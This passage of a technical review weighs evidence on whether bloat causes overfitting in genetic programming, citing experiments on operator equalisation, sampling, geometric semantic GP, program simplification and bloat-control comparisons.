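These results depend on the measure of overfitting. Magessi used the difference between test error and training error. In the invented run, that gap rises at every step, from 0.2 to 1.8, as does average program size, so their rank correlation is 1. The rank correlation between size and test error is −0.8, because test error fell for most of the run. A reader would conclude from the first figure that growth is harmful and from the second that it is helpful. The gap is also close to zero for a useless program that always predicts the same constant, because its error is about the same on both sets.

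Vanneschi and Castelli found a more modest benefit from reducing complexity during the search, which often reduced overfitting but never eliminated it. Mixing the outputs of earlier programs into the targets also helped only partially. Combining the two techniques eliminated overfitting on every problem they studied. The overfitting that remained when they controlled only complexity suggests that functional complexity isn't the whole explanation, although an imperfect measure of complexity could also account for it.

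### Size and test error side by side

Vanneschi and Castelli also report that program size does not correlate with performance on unseen data, and cite several earlier papers that found a weak correlation or none. This is strong evidence against a simple rule that smaller is better, but it does not rule out a relationship that changes direction as programs grow. If programs of 10, 30 and 50 nodes have test errors of 3, 1 and 3, the correlation is zero, yet choosing the 30-node program over either of the others cuts the error by two thirds.

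A system called neat-GP starts from small trees, groups similar ones into species and penalises programs in crowded species, which keeps a variety of sizes in the population. Trujillo (2016) compared five versions of it with standard GP and with a form of operator equalisation that forces an even spread of sizes. Each method had 30 runs on each of nine regression problems, whose targets come from known formulas without added noise. The table gives the median size and median test error of the best programs for three of the seven methods on four of the problems. The last column gives the rank correlation between size and test error, calculated from the medians for all seven methods.

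| Target | Standard GP | Operator equalisation | Full neat-GP | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x⁴ + x³ + x² + x | 19 nodes, 0 | 90.5 nodes, 0.019 | 30.5 nodes, 0.078 | 0.67 |
| 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/x | 125.5 nodes, 0.230 | 192 nodes, 0.196 | 38 nodes, 0.286 | −0.39 |
| exp(−(x − 1)²) / (1.2 + (y − 2.5)²) | 136 nodes, 0.094 | 181 nodes, 0.004 | 25 nodes, 0.120 | −0.75 |
| 1/(1 + x⁻⁴) + 1/(1 + y⁻⁴) | 85 nodes, 0.069 | 151 nodes, 0.095 | 10 nodes, 0.150 | −0.81 |

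On six of the nine problems the correlation is negative, so the methods with larger programs tended to have lower test error. Only one of the nine correlations is statistically significant at the 5% level, which with seven methods requires a magnitude of about 0.79. But there is no sign that larger programs generally did worse. On the third target in the table, the largest programs had less than a twentieth of standard GP's error.

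The evidence from the second target is mixed, although extra code might be expected to do the most damage there because the training inputs stop at 50 and the test inputs run up to 120. The version of neat-GP that uses ordinary subtree crossover had the lowest median error of all seven methods, 0.168 with 75.5 nodes, but its advantage over standard GP was not significant. Three other versions also produced smaller programs than standard GP, but their test error was significantly higher.

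These problems are a poor test of whether size controls prevent programs from fitting noise, because there is no noise to fit. Real classification data are more relevant. Trujillo used five datasets and compared standard GP with full neat-GP, among others:

| Dataset | Standard GP: nodes | Test error | Full neat-GP: nodes | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 41.5 | 5.8% | 17.5 | 9.1% |
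| Ionosphere | 59 | 11.4% | 14 | 13.3% |
| Parkinson's | 22 | 15.4% | 9 | 17.2% |
| Diabetes | 42.5 | 26.3% | 19 | 26.1% |
| Sonar | 50 | 29.8% | 6 | 27.4% |

The smaller programs had higher error on three datasets and lower error on two. The only significant difference was on breast cancer, where the smaller programs did worse. Trujillo describes the test error of the two methods as equivalent, which is fair for the other four datasets. On the sonar data, programs with six nodes did at least as well as programs with fifty, so most of the extra code was useless for prediction but not clearly harmful.

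Bloat controls can substantially reduce the computation that symbolic regression needs without significantly improving its predictions on unseen data. Traditional machine learning methods sometimes achieve lower test error than GP with less computation, so comparing two versions of GP gives little evidence about whether either is a good choice for the task.

Larger formulas also do not necessarily change more when the training data change, although the classical account of variance might suggest that they would. Operon and GP-GOMEA, two modern GP systems for symbolic regression, return larger formulas that are accurate and behave similarly across training samples. The larger size helps prevent systematic errors, a benefit lost under a strict size limit. Some other systems, such as ITEA, aim for small, consistent formulas and largely achieve that.

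### Simple operators with room to grow

Most measurements keep the function set fixed. Fitzgerald and Ryan (2014), in *On size, complexity and generalisation error in GP*, varied both the complexity of the functions and the program size limit on five binary classification problems. The simplest function set consistently had the best average performance, in many cases by a statistically significant margin. The best results combined this set with a size limit looser than the tightest one tested.

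Program size alone is hard to accept as the explanation for this. It makes more sense if the operators also affect how flexible the programs are. A formula built from a few simple operators may need more nodes to express a real pattern, so combining a simple operator set with a tight size limit could cause underfitting. The bound of Nomura and colleagues allows a rough comparison. With four leaf symbols and a loose depth limit, each node adds about 3.5 to the logarithm of the number of trees if there are two operators, and about 4.9 if there are eight. The bound is therefore about the same for 50 nodes with two operators as for 36 nodes with eight. This comparison leaves out how sharply each operator can bend the output, which may matter more. As noted earlier, a four-node formula with a sine can label certain sets of points in every possible way.

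The combination was best on five classification problems but may not carry over to regression. If the true relationship is a sine wave, removing the sine operator forces the search to approximate it with a long polynomial, as in the runs of Bomarito and colleagues. The simpler operator set would then produce larger programs and worse predictions outside the training range.

### Double descent

According to *Evaluating double descent in machine learning* (Cimadevila, 2025), in classical theory prediction error follows a U-shaped curve as complexity increases, with underfitting at low complexity and overfitting at high complexity. Many large neural networks do not follow this curve. In double descent, as a model becomes more flexible, its test error falls, rises to a peak near the point where the model can just fit every training case exactly, and then falls again, sometimes below its earlier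 minimum.

If GP showed double descent, a size limit could do harm by keeping programs near the size where test error peaks. Researchers have also reported double descent in linear regression, decision trees and boosting, but they disagree about how to interpret those cases.

Early results suggest that GP does not show a clear double descent curve in symbolic regression, whether complexity is measured by program size or by the choice of functions. This is probably because evolved formulas of any size rarely fit the training data exactly. A neural network with more adjustable weights than training cases can usually be tuned until its training error is almost zero. But GP has to find both the structure and the constants by trial and error, and extra nodes often do nothing. Kronberger and colleagues found that GP missed the best formula even when there were only about 80,000 to choose from.

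This failure to fit exactly gives GP some protection against noise. Evolved formulas can become large without strong overfitting, so the rise in test error on the right side of the classical U-shaped curve is also weak. At least for regression problems like these, the reasons to limit size are readability and computing time more than test error.

### Correlation and cause

During a run, programs grow and training error falls as the generations pass. A correlation between program size and test error, such as the one in the noisy runs of Bomarito and colleagues, therefore does not establish that size is the cause.

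Pooling several runs can reverse the direction of a correlation. Suppose programs in one run grow from 20 to 40 nodes while test error rises from 3.0 to 3.2, and programs in another grow from 60 to 80 nodes while test error rises from 2.0 to 2.2. Within each run, larger programs have higher test error. Across all four points, however, the correlation between size and error is −0.79, because the second run found a better formula that happened to be longer. Both correlations are correct, but neither measures the effect of limiting program size.

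Comparing only programs with the same training error from the same generation would remove some of this confusion. But programs of different sizes usually also have different ancestors and use different variables, and the comparison would count the effects of those differences as effects of size. A weak correlation between size and test error doesn't prove that size is harmless either, since extra nodes might capture real patterns in some programs and fit noise in others, and the effects could cancel. An experimenter can separate these possibilities by deliberately changing one factor in a run. Magessi cites several such runs in which operator equalisation kept programs free of bloat but the programs still overfitted.

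## Experiments that change bloat or overfitting separately

Operator equalisation limits how many programs of each size the population can hold, and it can stop bloat completely. Silva and Leonardo Vanneschi used it to test whether stopping bloat would also stop overfitting, using data on drug molecules, where standard GP both bloats and overfits.

### Removing bloat

*Operator equalisation, bloat and overfitting* (Silva and Vanneschi, 2009) compared two versions of operator equalisation with standard GP for predicting human oral bioavailability, the percentage of a swallowed dose that reaches the bloodstream. Both versions avoided bloat. Their programs were smaller than those from standard GP and predicted bioavailability no worse on unseen compounds.

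In *Using Operator Equalisation for Prediction of Drug Toxicity with Genetic Programming*, Vanneschi and Silva (2009) turned to toxicity. They suspected that bloat was causing overfitting and that removing it would therefore help. Both versions again prevented bloat, but the programs still overfitted. They concluded that bloat and overfitting are independent. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that programs can overfit without bloat, because bloat might still make overfitting worse. In *Bloat free genetic programming*, Silva and Vanneschi (2012) returned to bioavailability and again reported unexpected behaviour related to overfitting.

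Small programs can easily overfit data like these. Each bioavailability run trained on a random 182 of the 260 compounds. Even if all 241 molecular features were random numbers, the one that best matched the target would typically have a correlation of about 0.2 with it on the training data. A one-node program is enough to fit this chance correlation. Size controls do little to prevent this because they do not limit how many features the search tries.

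Silva later tried to rebuild operator equalisation by combining brood recombination, which should keep out tiny programs, with dynamic limits, which should keep out needlessly large ones. The experiment compared 16 methods on the bioavailability data, using populations of 500 programs over 50 generations.

No combination came close to operator equalisation, although the broods kept small programs out. In Silva's example runs, program sizes reached about 400 nodes under standard GP and about 150 under operator equalisation.

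Silva suspects that the reason is the almost even spread of program sizes, which turned out to be an accident. Almost every generation contained a few programs with enormous errors, which distorted the number of places each size class received. Suppose fitness is the worst error in the population minus the program's own error. If the worst error is 90, size classes with average errors of 30 and 60 have average fitnesses of 60 and 30, so the better class gets twice as many places. If the worst error is 10,000, the average fitnesses are 9,970 and 9,940, and the two classes get almost the same number. The search therefore kept working on short programs long after longer ones had become better.

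Silva then deliberately gave every size class the same capacity. This version reached significantly lower training error than all the other methods, and its final average program size was about the same as under ordinary operator equalisation. Its test error was lower than the others' at one stage, but then it overfitted. By the end, test error did not differ significantly between any of the 16 methods, so the better fit to the training data brought no lasting gain on unseen data.

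Two features of the experiment weaken it as a test of size alone. Operator equalisation generates children that it then rejects, so it searches more per generation than standard GP, and the extra search may cause overfitting that cancels a benefit from smaller programs. The comparison also had only 20 or 30 runs per method (Silva gives both numbers). With 20 runs, even a simple t-test between two methods has only about a one in three chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation.

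### Changing the training cases

In *An Exploration of Generalization and Overfitting in Genetic Programming*, Gonçalves (2016) kept the size rules the same and changed the data that determine fitness. This work used random sampling, which draws a new subset of the training cases in every generation and ignores the rest.

Suppose there are 100 training cases. Program A has an error of 1 on 99 of them and an error of 10 on one outlier. Program B fits the outlier exactly, but its error on the others is 1.1. B has the lower MSE over all 100 cases (1.20 against 1.99), but A would win 99% of comparisons on a single case drawn at random. Selection on single random cases therefore usually rejects a program that fits a few outliers by making its other predictions slightly worse.

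The experiments used three drug datasets:

| Dataset | Target | Compounds | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioavailability | Percentage of an oral dose that reaches the bloodstream | 359 | 241 |
| Protein binding | Percentage of a dose that binds to proteins in blood plasma | 131 | 627 |
| Toxicity | Dose that kills half of the test animals | 234 | 626 |

Gonçalves used half of each dataset for training and the other half for testing. Each method had 30 runs of 200 generations, with 500 programs and the usual depth limit of 17. The samples Gonçalves tried contained either one case or 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 95% of the training data.

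The smallest samples gave the lowest median test errors. Test error was significantly lower than in standard GP on all three datasets with 5% samples (three to nine compounds), and on protein binding and toxicity with a single compound per generation. Samples of half the training data or more still led to clear overfitting.

The programs evolved on tiny samples were also much smaller, although the fitness calculation did not penalise size. The size-evolution equation suggests that this happened because code that fits particular cases gives larger programs a less reliable advantage when the cases keep changing. The experiment shows that a search can overfit less without a rule against size. But because sampling changed both program size and overfitting, it does not show how much of the improvement came from the smaller programs.

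Programs learn slowly from one case at a time, so Gonçalves also mixed single-case generations with generations that use all the training data. In random interleaved sampling, each generation has a set probability of using a single random case instead of all the data. When that probability was 75%, test error was significantly lower than in standard GP on all three datasets. At 50%, it was significantly lower on bioavailability and protein binding. A fixed schedule with 10 to 50 full-data generations after each single-case generation behaved like standard GP.

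Sampling might only delay overfitting, since a sampled run uses less data in 200 generations. Gonçalves therefore extended the 50% runs to 400 generations and the 75% runs to 800, which gave them about as many full-data generations as standard GP. In five of the six comparisons, the extended runs still had significantly lower test error than standard GP. In the sixth, on protein binding at 50%, test error was considerably worse than in the shorter runs. Gonçalves concludes that the method prevents overfitting, which fits the other five comparisons, but the 50% version may only have delayed it on protein binding, the smallest dataset.

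An earlier experiment by Liu and Khoshgoftaar (2004), which Gonçalves reviews, comes closer to separating the two effects. They evolved classifiers that predict which software modules will have faults, using a second fitness function that favoured short programs. They compared runs that used all the training data with runs that used a random half in each generation. For one software release, 12 of 15 models overfitted without sampling and none did with it. For another, 13 overfitted without sampling and 4 with it. For a third, no model overfitted either way. In the first two releases, the preference for short programs did not prevent overfitting, and sampling greatly reduced it. The samples are small, though, and all the data came from one telecommunications system.

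Reducing overfitting can make programs larger. Gonçalves describes an experiment by Da Costa and Landry (2006), who accepted any output within a narrow band around the target as correct. This removes the reward for fitting noise smaller than the band. They tried nine widths on one regression dataset. Test error was lowest with a band of 1%, and the programs evolved with bands of up to 1% were the largest of all. Wider bands gave smaller programs, but by 10% test error was no longer lower than with ordinary training.

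Vanneschi and Gustafson (2009) kept a list of programs that did well on the training data but badly on validation data, and steered selection away from similar ones. On the bioavailability problem, this gave lower test error and smaller programs than standard GP. The programs on the list were much larger on average than those of standard GP. Large size and overfitting therefore occurred together in these runs, although other experiments show that each can occur without the other.

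### Programs that have to grow

In geometric semantic GP, every child is larger than its parents. Alberto Moraglio and colleagues introduced this form of GP in 2012, with operators that act predictably on a program's outputs:

crossover: child = T₁·R + (1 − R)·T₂

mutation: child = T + m·(R₁ − R₂)

T, T₁ and T₂ are parents, the Rs are new random programs, and m is the mutation step. In crossover, R's outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the child's output lies between its parents' outputs on every input. The search has no dead ends, because some mutation will bring a program's outputs closer to the targets unless they already match.

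The cost is size. If each random program has five nodes, crossover produces a child with 15 more nodes than its parents have together, and mutation adds 14 nodes. Starting from programs of seven nodes, the sizes are:

| Generation | Crossover only | Mutation only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 29 | 21 |
| 2 | 73 | 35 |
| 3 | 161 | 49 |
| 5 | 689 | 77 |
| 10 | 22,513 | 147 |

After 20 generations of crossover, a program would have 23 million nodes. In 2013, Vanneschi and colleagues found a way to run such searches on real data by storing each program's outputs and calculating a child's outputs from those of its parents, without building the trees.

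Vanneschi and colleagues reported that these programs predicted unseen data well, whereas they should predict very badly if size caused overfitting. Gonçalves traced the good results to their version of mutation, which passes both random programs through the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) to keep their outputs between 0 and 1. One mutation can therefore change a prediction by at most m on any input. Under the original definition, which has no such limit, a mutation with m = 1, R₁ = x·x and R₂ = x changes the output by 2 at x = 2 and by 9,900 at x = 100.

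Gonçalves compared the two kinds of mutation on the three drug datasets, with 100 programs, 500 generations, 30 runs and 70% of the data for training. Unbounded mutation fitted the training data faster but generally overfitted, even with a small step of 0.1. Bounded mutation generalised well even with a step of 100, and had significantly lower test error than both unbounded mutation and standard GP on every dataset. On bioavailability, which is a percentage, the plot of final test errors under unbounded mutation needed a scale up to 6,000.

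Program size can't explain this difference. In the runs with mutation alone, the bounded programs were larger, because the logistic functions add nodes. Two other ways of bounding the outputs worked about as well as the logistic function.

Without crossover, programs grew linearly instead of exponentially, but test error did not change significantly under either kind of mutation. Gonçalves also ran standard GP with and without the limit of 17 levels. Test error was similar on two datasets, but on protein binding the version with the limit overfitted more.

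### Why bounded steps can generalise

The bound alone guarantees little, since 500 mutations with a step of 1 could move a prediction by 500. Gonçalves argues that once the search has learned what it can from the data, about half of the changes improve a prediction on unseen data and half worsen it, so they largely cancel. If the changes were independent and each had a standard deviation of 0.3, 500 of them would typically move a prediction by about 7. Without a bound, the changes might not cancel, because one huge change can outweigh all the others.

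The finished program is also a weighted sum of many random programs, so it resembles an ensemble. Ensembles combine many models so that their errors partly cancel, and they can be very large and still predict well. This explanation is plausible, but none of the experiments separates it from the effect of the bound.

Bounded mutation stops generalising when the step is free to grow. Gonçalves tried calculating the best step for each mutation by least squares:

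m = Σ rᵢdᵢ / Σ rᵢ²

Here rᵢ is the output of R₁ − R₂ on training case i, and dᵢ is the parent's remaining error, which is the target minus the parent's output. Suppose the remaining errors on three cases are 1, −1 and 2, and R₁ − R₂ gives 0.01, 0 and 0.01. The best step is then 0.03/0.0002 = 150. The mutation changes each training prediction by at most 1.5, but it changes the prediction by 150 on a new input where R₁ − R₂ equals 1.

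These searches fitted the training data very quickly and soon overfitted, whether the random programs were bounded or unbounded. At least 93% of the mutations improved on the best program so far. Test error was competitive after a single mutation, especially in a version that also fitted a weight for the parent, so stopping there would give a small program with good predictions. Added nodes alone don't explain the later overfitting, because mutation with a fixed step adds nodes in the same way and generalises well.

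### Adding a way to shrink

*SLIM-GSGP* (Vanneschi, 2024) introduced a version of geometric semantic GP that does not bloat. *Slim_gsgp* (Rosenfeld, Farinati and colleagues, 2025) describes its two kinds of mutation. Inflate mutation, the paper's name for ordinary mutation, adds a term m·(R₁ − R₂), and deflate mutation removes a term that an earlier mutation added. Because R₁ and R₂ come from the same random distribution, subtracting a term is as valid a random change as adding one, and it also changes each prediction by at most m.

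For example, after three inflate mutations a program is T plus three terms. Removing the second term leaves T plus the first and third, so the child is smaller than its parent. In many of the experiments, 70% of mutations deflate and 30% inflate. At these rates, mutation alone would shrink programs, so they grow only if selection favours the added terms.

Rosenfeld and colleagues compared SLIM-GSGP with standard GP and ordinary geometric semantic GP on six datasets, with 30 runs of 2,000 generations. No method had the lowest error on every dataset. The SLIM versions that multiply a program by a factor close to 1 usually balanced accuracy and size better than those that add a small term. Rosenfeld and colleagues report that SLIM models are often about as accurate as those of ordinary geometric semantic GP and orders of magnitude smaller. Most of the built-in growth was therefore unnecessary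 for prediction, but removing it did not reliably improve prediction.

Differences between SLIM versions are no more consistent. Rosenfeld and Vanneschi (2026), in *From Six to Two*, mixed several kinds of mutation term in the same program and compared the results on five datasets. On residential building sales data, their multiplicative version produced significantly larger programs than one of the earlier versions and had significantly lower test error. On stock market data, it produced larger programs than another version and had significantly higher test error. The first result could easily be chance, because its p-value is 0.044 and the study made 35 comparisons. The second has a p-value of 0.0005.

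Removing terms may help more when the data contain useless variables. Farinati and Vanneschi (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Feature Selection Ability of SLIM-GSGP*, added 1, 5, 10 or 50 columns of random numbers to seven datasets. With the traditional mutation, the extra columns significantly raised test error in 23 of 28 cases for ordinary geometric semantic GP and in 16 of 28 for SLIM.

The difference was largest on the three drug datasets, with 10 of 12 cases against 2. But the useless extra variables also raised training error in all 12 of those cases for ordinary geometric semantic GP. Overfitting would lower training error, so the variables seem mainly to have made the search less effective. Removing terms can therefore improve predictions for reasons that have little to do with overfitting.

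### Shortening programs that already pass every training case

The experiments described so far changed the search, so the programs they compared differed in more than size. Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification*, avoided this problem by shortening finished programs without changing their results on the training data. The programs solve exercises from introductory programming courses, such as finding the median of three numbers. They were evolved with PushGP, a system in which program instructions take their inputs from stacks, one for each data type.

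The method removes a few random pieces of a program and runs what is left on every training case. If all the errors are the same as before, it keeps the shorter program; otherwise it restores the old one. It repeats this 10,000 times, which takes as many program evaluations as ten generations of 1,000 programs. Helmuth and colleagues tried five variants, some of which could put pieces back or replace an instruction with one that does nothing.

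Like pruning, this can change what a program does on new inputs. For example, an instruction has no effect if the stack it needs is empty on every training case, but a new input may put something on that stack.

Helmuth and colleagues started from 899 programs for 24 problems. Every program passed all its training cases, and 65% also passed every test case. Most average program sizes fell by half or more. They simplified each program 100 times with each variant, which gave almost 450,000 results:

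| Before simplification | After: passed all test cases | After: failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Passed all test cases | 289,265 | 3,735 |
| Failed at least one | 53,787 | 102,617 |

The share of programs that passed every test case rose to 76%. Simplifying a failing program produced one that passed about 34% of the time, while simplifying a passing program broke it only 1.3% of the time. Since the training results stayed the same, the improvement must come from removing or replacing code that was unnecessary for the training cases but caused errors on new ones.

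Of the five variants, the one that produced the smallest programs had the worst average rank for generalisation, though the differences were not significant. Programs that shrank below about 25 instructions and code blocks were much more likely to start passing the tests than programs that stayed large. This is less convincing evidence about the effect of size, because harder problems may need longer programs and also make generalisation harder.

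The evidence is much weaker than the number of results suggests, because each program contributes about 500 of them. Nine of the 24 problems had eight programs or fewer, and four of those had only one or two. Six problems supplied 61% of the programs. On the only problem where simplification did harm, five of the six programs were unaffected. The sixth passed the tests after only 37 of 100 simplifications with one variant and 45 of 100 with another.

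The result may also not carry over to symbolic regression. The programming exercises have exact answers, so there is no noise to fit. On noisy data, the method would leave noise-fitting code in place because removing it changes the training errors. Helmuth and colleagues add that programs in PushGP don't tend to keep growing as they usually do in genetic programming, so the unnecessary code they removed may not have come from bloat.

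### What the experiments establish together

Stopping bloat does not reliably stop overfitting, and large programs can predict unseen data well if each added piece has only a limited effect on new inputs. Shortening a program helps when it removes code that would give bad outputs on those inputs. The experiments establish these effects as causal, which the correlations between size and test error could not do, but none estimates how much of the test error in an ordinary run comes from bloat.

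The evidence is also narrow for the number of papers. The studies of operator equalisation, sampling and geometric semantic GP come largely from overlapping groups of researchers and depend heavily on the same few drug datasets, with at most 359 compounds. Thirty runs on such a dataset use thirty random splits of the same compounds. A very small p-value therefore shows that a difference is stable across those splits, but it doesn't show whether the difference would appear in data with thousands of cases and only a few variables.

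## Trials that compare size controls on unseen data

In the best-known comparison of size controls, *A Comparison of Bloat Control Methods for Genetic Programming* (2006), Sean Luke and Liviu Panait added nine other controls, one at a time, to a depth limit. They looked for settings that made trees smaller without making fitness worse. The comparison does not show which control gives the lowest test error. Their four problems were a symbolic regression of x⁴ + x³ + x² + x, steering an artificial ant along a trail of food, five-bit parity, and the 11-bit multiplexer, in which three inputs select which of the other eight the program must return.

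None of these problems had a separate test set. For parity and the multiplexer, the fitness calculation already covers every possible input (32 and 2,048, respectively), so no unseen inputs exist. A high rank in this comparison means that a control keeps programs small with little loss of training fitness, but the ranking doesn't measure test error.

Naik and Dabhi ran a similar comparison in 2013. Their title refers to improving generalisation, but they too measured only tree size and fitness on the data used in the search. They tried the Tarpeian method, double tournaments and both kinds of bucketing on six noise-free formulas, with 40 runs of 50 generations and 1,000 programs. They judged double tournaments and the Tarpeian method the most dependable and then combined the two.

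They report that the combination improved the results, but their fitness formula, 1/(1 + error), under which higher values are better, suggests that it made them worse. On 3x³ + 11x² + 14x + 6, double tournaments alone gave programs of 89 nodes and a mean fitness of 0.0112. Adding the Tarpeian method at its strongest setting cut the programs to 45 nodes and the mean fitness to 0.0036, which means the error rose from roughly 88 to 278. The results also seem to contain a copying error, because four of the Tarpeian results for 3x²y + 4xy + y match those for x⁴ + x³ + x² + x in both fitness and size, to every printed digit.

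### Small trials with mixed results

Some researchers doubted early on that shorter programs predict better. Cavaretta and Chellapilla (1999), in *Data Mining using Genetic Programming*, reported that programs of low complexity may have higher error on unseen data. One such case is enough to refute the rule that the shorter program is always preferable, but it doesn't show how often the rule is wrong.

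Mahler, Robilliard and Fonlupt (2005), in *Tarpeian Bloat Control and Generalization Accuracy*, asked whether the Tarpeian method acts as a kind of Occam's razor by favouring short formulas that generalize to new cases. On symbolic regression problems, the method made programs smaller, but accuracy on unseen data rose on some problems and fell on others. They recommended tuning the method carefully to each problem.

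Two trials on classification were more favourable. In *Multiobjective Parsimony Enforcement for Superior Generalisation Performance* (2004), Bernstein, Li and colleagues used the NSGA-II algorithm to minimise error and size together, which avoids having to choose a size penalty. On the one problem they tried, programs became far smaller and generalised better. In *Genetic Programming, Validation Sets, and Parsimony Pressure* (2006), Gagné, Schoenauer and colleagues tested parsimony pressure and the use of validation data to choose the final program. Trees became much smaller, which is good for users who want readable programs, while test accuracy stayed about the same and varied less between runs.

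*Exploring Overfitting in Genetic Programming* (Paris, Robilliard and Fonlupt, 2003) compared basic GP with two alternatives, size-fair crossover and boosting. Boosting trains a series of programs, gives more weight to the cases that earlier programs got wrong, and combines all their predictions. The comparison is useful because size-fair crossover restrains growth, while boosting makes the final predictor larger. If boosting resisted overfitting better, small size could not be the reason. The study used only one regression problem and one classification problem, too few to rank the methods in general.

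### Switching the control on when a run overfits

Most size controls act throughout a run, including the generations in which larger programs still predict better. In the 2010 thesis, Kronberger tried acting only when the run seemed to be overfitting, judged by the correlation between training and validation fitness described earlier. When this correlation is high, selection for training fitness also favours programs that do well on the validation data. In one run on the Boston Housing data, which relate house prices to 13 variables, the correlation reached 0.82 in generation 8 but fell to −0.06 by generation 90, when training fitness was almost useless for predicting validation fitness.

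One version uses covariant parsimony pressure to reduce the average program size by 5% per generation when the correlation falls too low, and to increase it by 5% per generation once the correlation recovers. Ten generations would shrink the average by 40% or increase it by 63%. Another version prunes every program in the population. Kronberger included the best programs because they are the most likely to have overfitted.

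The trigger can activate when there is no overfitting, because the correlation is also low when programs still underfit or when the population has converged on a few programs with nearly equal fitness. Kronberger's runs on a second real dataset, Chemical-I, may be an example. Standard GP without a size limit had a low correlation there but did not overfit, even though its final programs averaged 1,543 nodes.

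Each setting had 30 runs of 100 generations with 2,000 programs. For the final comparison, Kronberger took the program with the best training fitness from each run and calculated its R² on separate test data. R² here is the squared correlation between predictions and targets, so 1 − R² is the share of the variation the predictions leave unexplained.

A fixed limit of 250 nodes and 17 levels had almost no effect on test error. On Chemical-I, it cut the final programs from 1,543 nodes to 205, and the unexplained share fell from 57% to 56%. On Housing, it cut them from 2,207 nodes to 227, and the share rose from 70% to 72%. Both changes in the unexplained share are well within the margin of error.

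Pruning triggered by overfitting gave the best result on Chemical-I, leaving 49% unexplained with programs of 105 nodes. Its 8-point gain over standard GP is probably real, since the 95% confidence intervals are ±5 points for standard GP and ±4 for pruning. On Housing, pruning gained only 2 points, which could easily be chance. Triggered covariant pressure gained 2 points on Chemical-I and 5 on Housing, but neither gain is clearly distinguishable from chance.

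Constant covariant pressure worsened performance on Chemical-I, where it reduced the final programs to 31 nodes but raised the unexplained share from 57% to 64%. On Housing, standard GP with constant pressure still overfitted, though Kronberger judged it better than the fixed limits. The final figures for Housing cover constant pressure only in combination with offspring selection, a form of GP that mainly accepts children that outperform their parents. That combination cut the unexplained share from 70% to 58%, the best result on Housing, with programs of 34 nodes.

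The training results suggest that the gains came mostly from better search. On Housing, triggered covariant pressure cut the unexplained share of the training data from 55% to 24%, but that of the test data only from 70% to 65%. The gap between the two grew from 15 points to 41. By the measure in Magessi's thesis, which uses this gap, overfitting became much worse even though test error fell slightly. On Chemical-I, triggered pruning also improved the training fit, reducing the unexplained share from 46% to 40%. If pruning had worked only by removing code that fitted noise, the training fit should have become worse.

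Kronberger also tried pruning the branches that looked least useful on the validation data. Because this lets the validation data shape the programs directly, Kronberger warned that the search might overfit both the training and validation data. Pruning did no harm on Housing, but on Chemical-I it gave the worst test result of all, leaving 77% of the test data unexplained. The programs also left 71% of the training data unexplained, which looks more like underfitting than overfitting.

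### Evaluation time as a measure of complexity

Counting nodes gives a sine and a plus sign the same complexity. In *Evolving Simple and Accurate Symbolic Regression Models via Asynchronous Parallel Computing*, Sambo, Azad and colleagues (2021) instead measure complexity by evaluation time, the time a computer takes to run a program on the data. To check that evaluation time reflects more than size, they timed random programs of 10 to 300 nodes built from four sets of functions. Programs of the same size took longer if they contained sines and cosines. In 300 milliseconds, the computer could run a program of additions and subtractions more than twice as large as one built from sines and cosines.

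Within each set of functions, though, time rose closely with size. Running time would probably fail as a measure on some of the examples that Sambo and colleagues use against node counts. They point out that 9x + 6x + 3x + 2x + x is larger than sin(x) but is only a straight line. It has 17 nodes to sin(x)'s 2, so it probably also takes longer to run. They also note that sin(9x) fluctuates more than sin(2x) at the same size, but the two take about the same time to run.

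Timings also depend on what else the computer is doing. Sambo and colleagues stopped background services, locked the processor speed and reserved processors for the experiments, which made repeated measurements much more consistent. Timings still depend on the hardware, so a search that uses them may proceed differently on another machine.

Asynchronous parallel GP uses evaluation time to control program size without penalising slow programs. It breeds and evaluates up to 50 children at once. As soon as a child's evaluation ends, the system draws five programs from the population and replaces the worst of them with the child if the child is fitter. A fast child can therefore become a parent while slower ones are still running. Accuracy alone decides whether a child enters the population, so a slow but accurate program can still enter, but later.

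### Racing programs against double tournaments

Sambo and colleagues compared this race with standard GP and with double tournaments. Each double tournament began with a round on size, which the smaller of two programs won 70% of the time. Every method used 500 programs, a depth limit of 17 levels and 35,000 evaluations per run. They ran each method 50 times on each of six regression problems, with 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing. Fitness was 1/(1 + MSE), so higher was better.

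On all six problems, the programs in the final population had significantly higher test fitness with the race than with either of the other methods. They were also smaller than those of standard GP on five problems, but larger on the Dow Chemical data.

The next table compares the best programs from each method with the best from standard GP. Sambo and colleagues give percentages comparing the race with standard GP and with double tournaments. Dividing one by the other gives the table's figures for double tournaments.

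| Problem | Cases | Double tournament: size | Test fitness | Race: size | Test fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise | 1,503 | −54% | +4% | −47% | +25% |
| Boston Housing | 506 | −82% | −26% | −1% | +7% |
| Concrete strength | 1,030 | −72% | +10% | −45% | +22% |
| Dow Chemical | 1,066 | −58% | −0.4% | −86% | +2% |
| Energy efficiency | 768 | −42% | −39% | −18% | +3% |
| y²x⁶ − 2.13y⁴x⁴ + y⁶x² | 250 | −89% | −2% | −11% | +0.1% |

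Double tournaments made the best programs smaller every time, but test fitness rose on only two problems and fell on four. The falls on Housing and Energy correspond to MSEs at least 34% and 64% higher, respectively. Sambo and colleagues used test fitness to choose the best programs, so these figures are not clean test errors. Choosing this way favours any method whose programs vary a lot, since one of them is more likely to match the test data by luck. The averages over the final population avoid this problem, but a user keeps only one of the 500 programs.

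The double tournaments seem to have caused underfitting. Sambo and colleagues counted the evaluations each method needed to reach standard GP's average training fitness, and double tournaments needed more than standard GP on all six problems. On the Energy data, double tournaments needed 34,842 evaluations on average, compared with 28,852 for standard GP. A run that never reached the target was counted as 35,000, so nearly every double-tournament run must have missed the target or reached it only near the end.

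Giving each method the same number of evaluations also puts those that produce small programs at a disadvantage, because small programs take less time to evaluate. On Housing, the best programs from double tournaments were less than a fifth as large as those from standard GP. If the rest of the population was similarly small, double tournaments could have run about five times as many evaluations in the same computing time. Sambo and colleagues did not test whether those extra evaluations would have let double tournaments catch up.

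It is also unclear how much of the race's advantage comes from favouring fast programs. While 50 children are running, the system chooses parents from a population that does not yet contain them. This delay may slow the spread of the current best programs and so preserve diversity. Giving each child a random delay would show whether speed itself matters.

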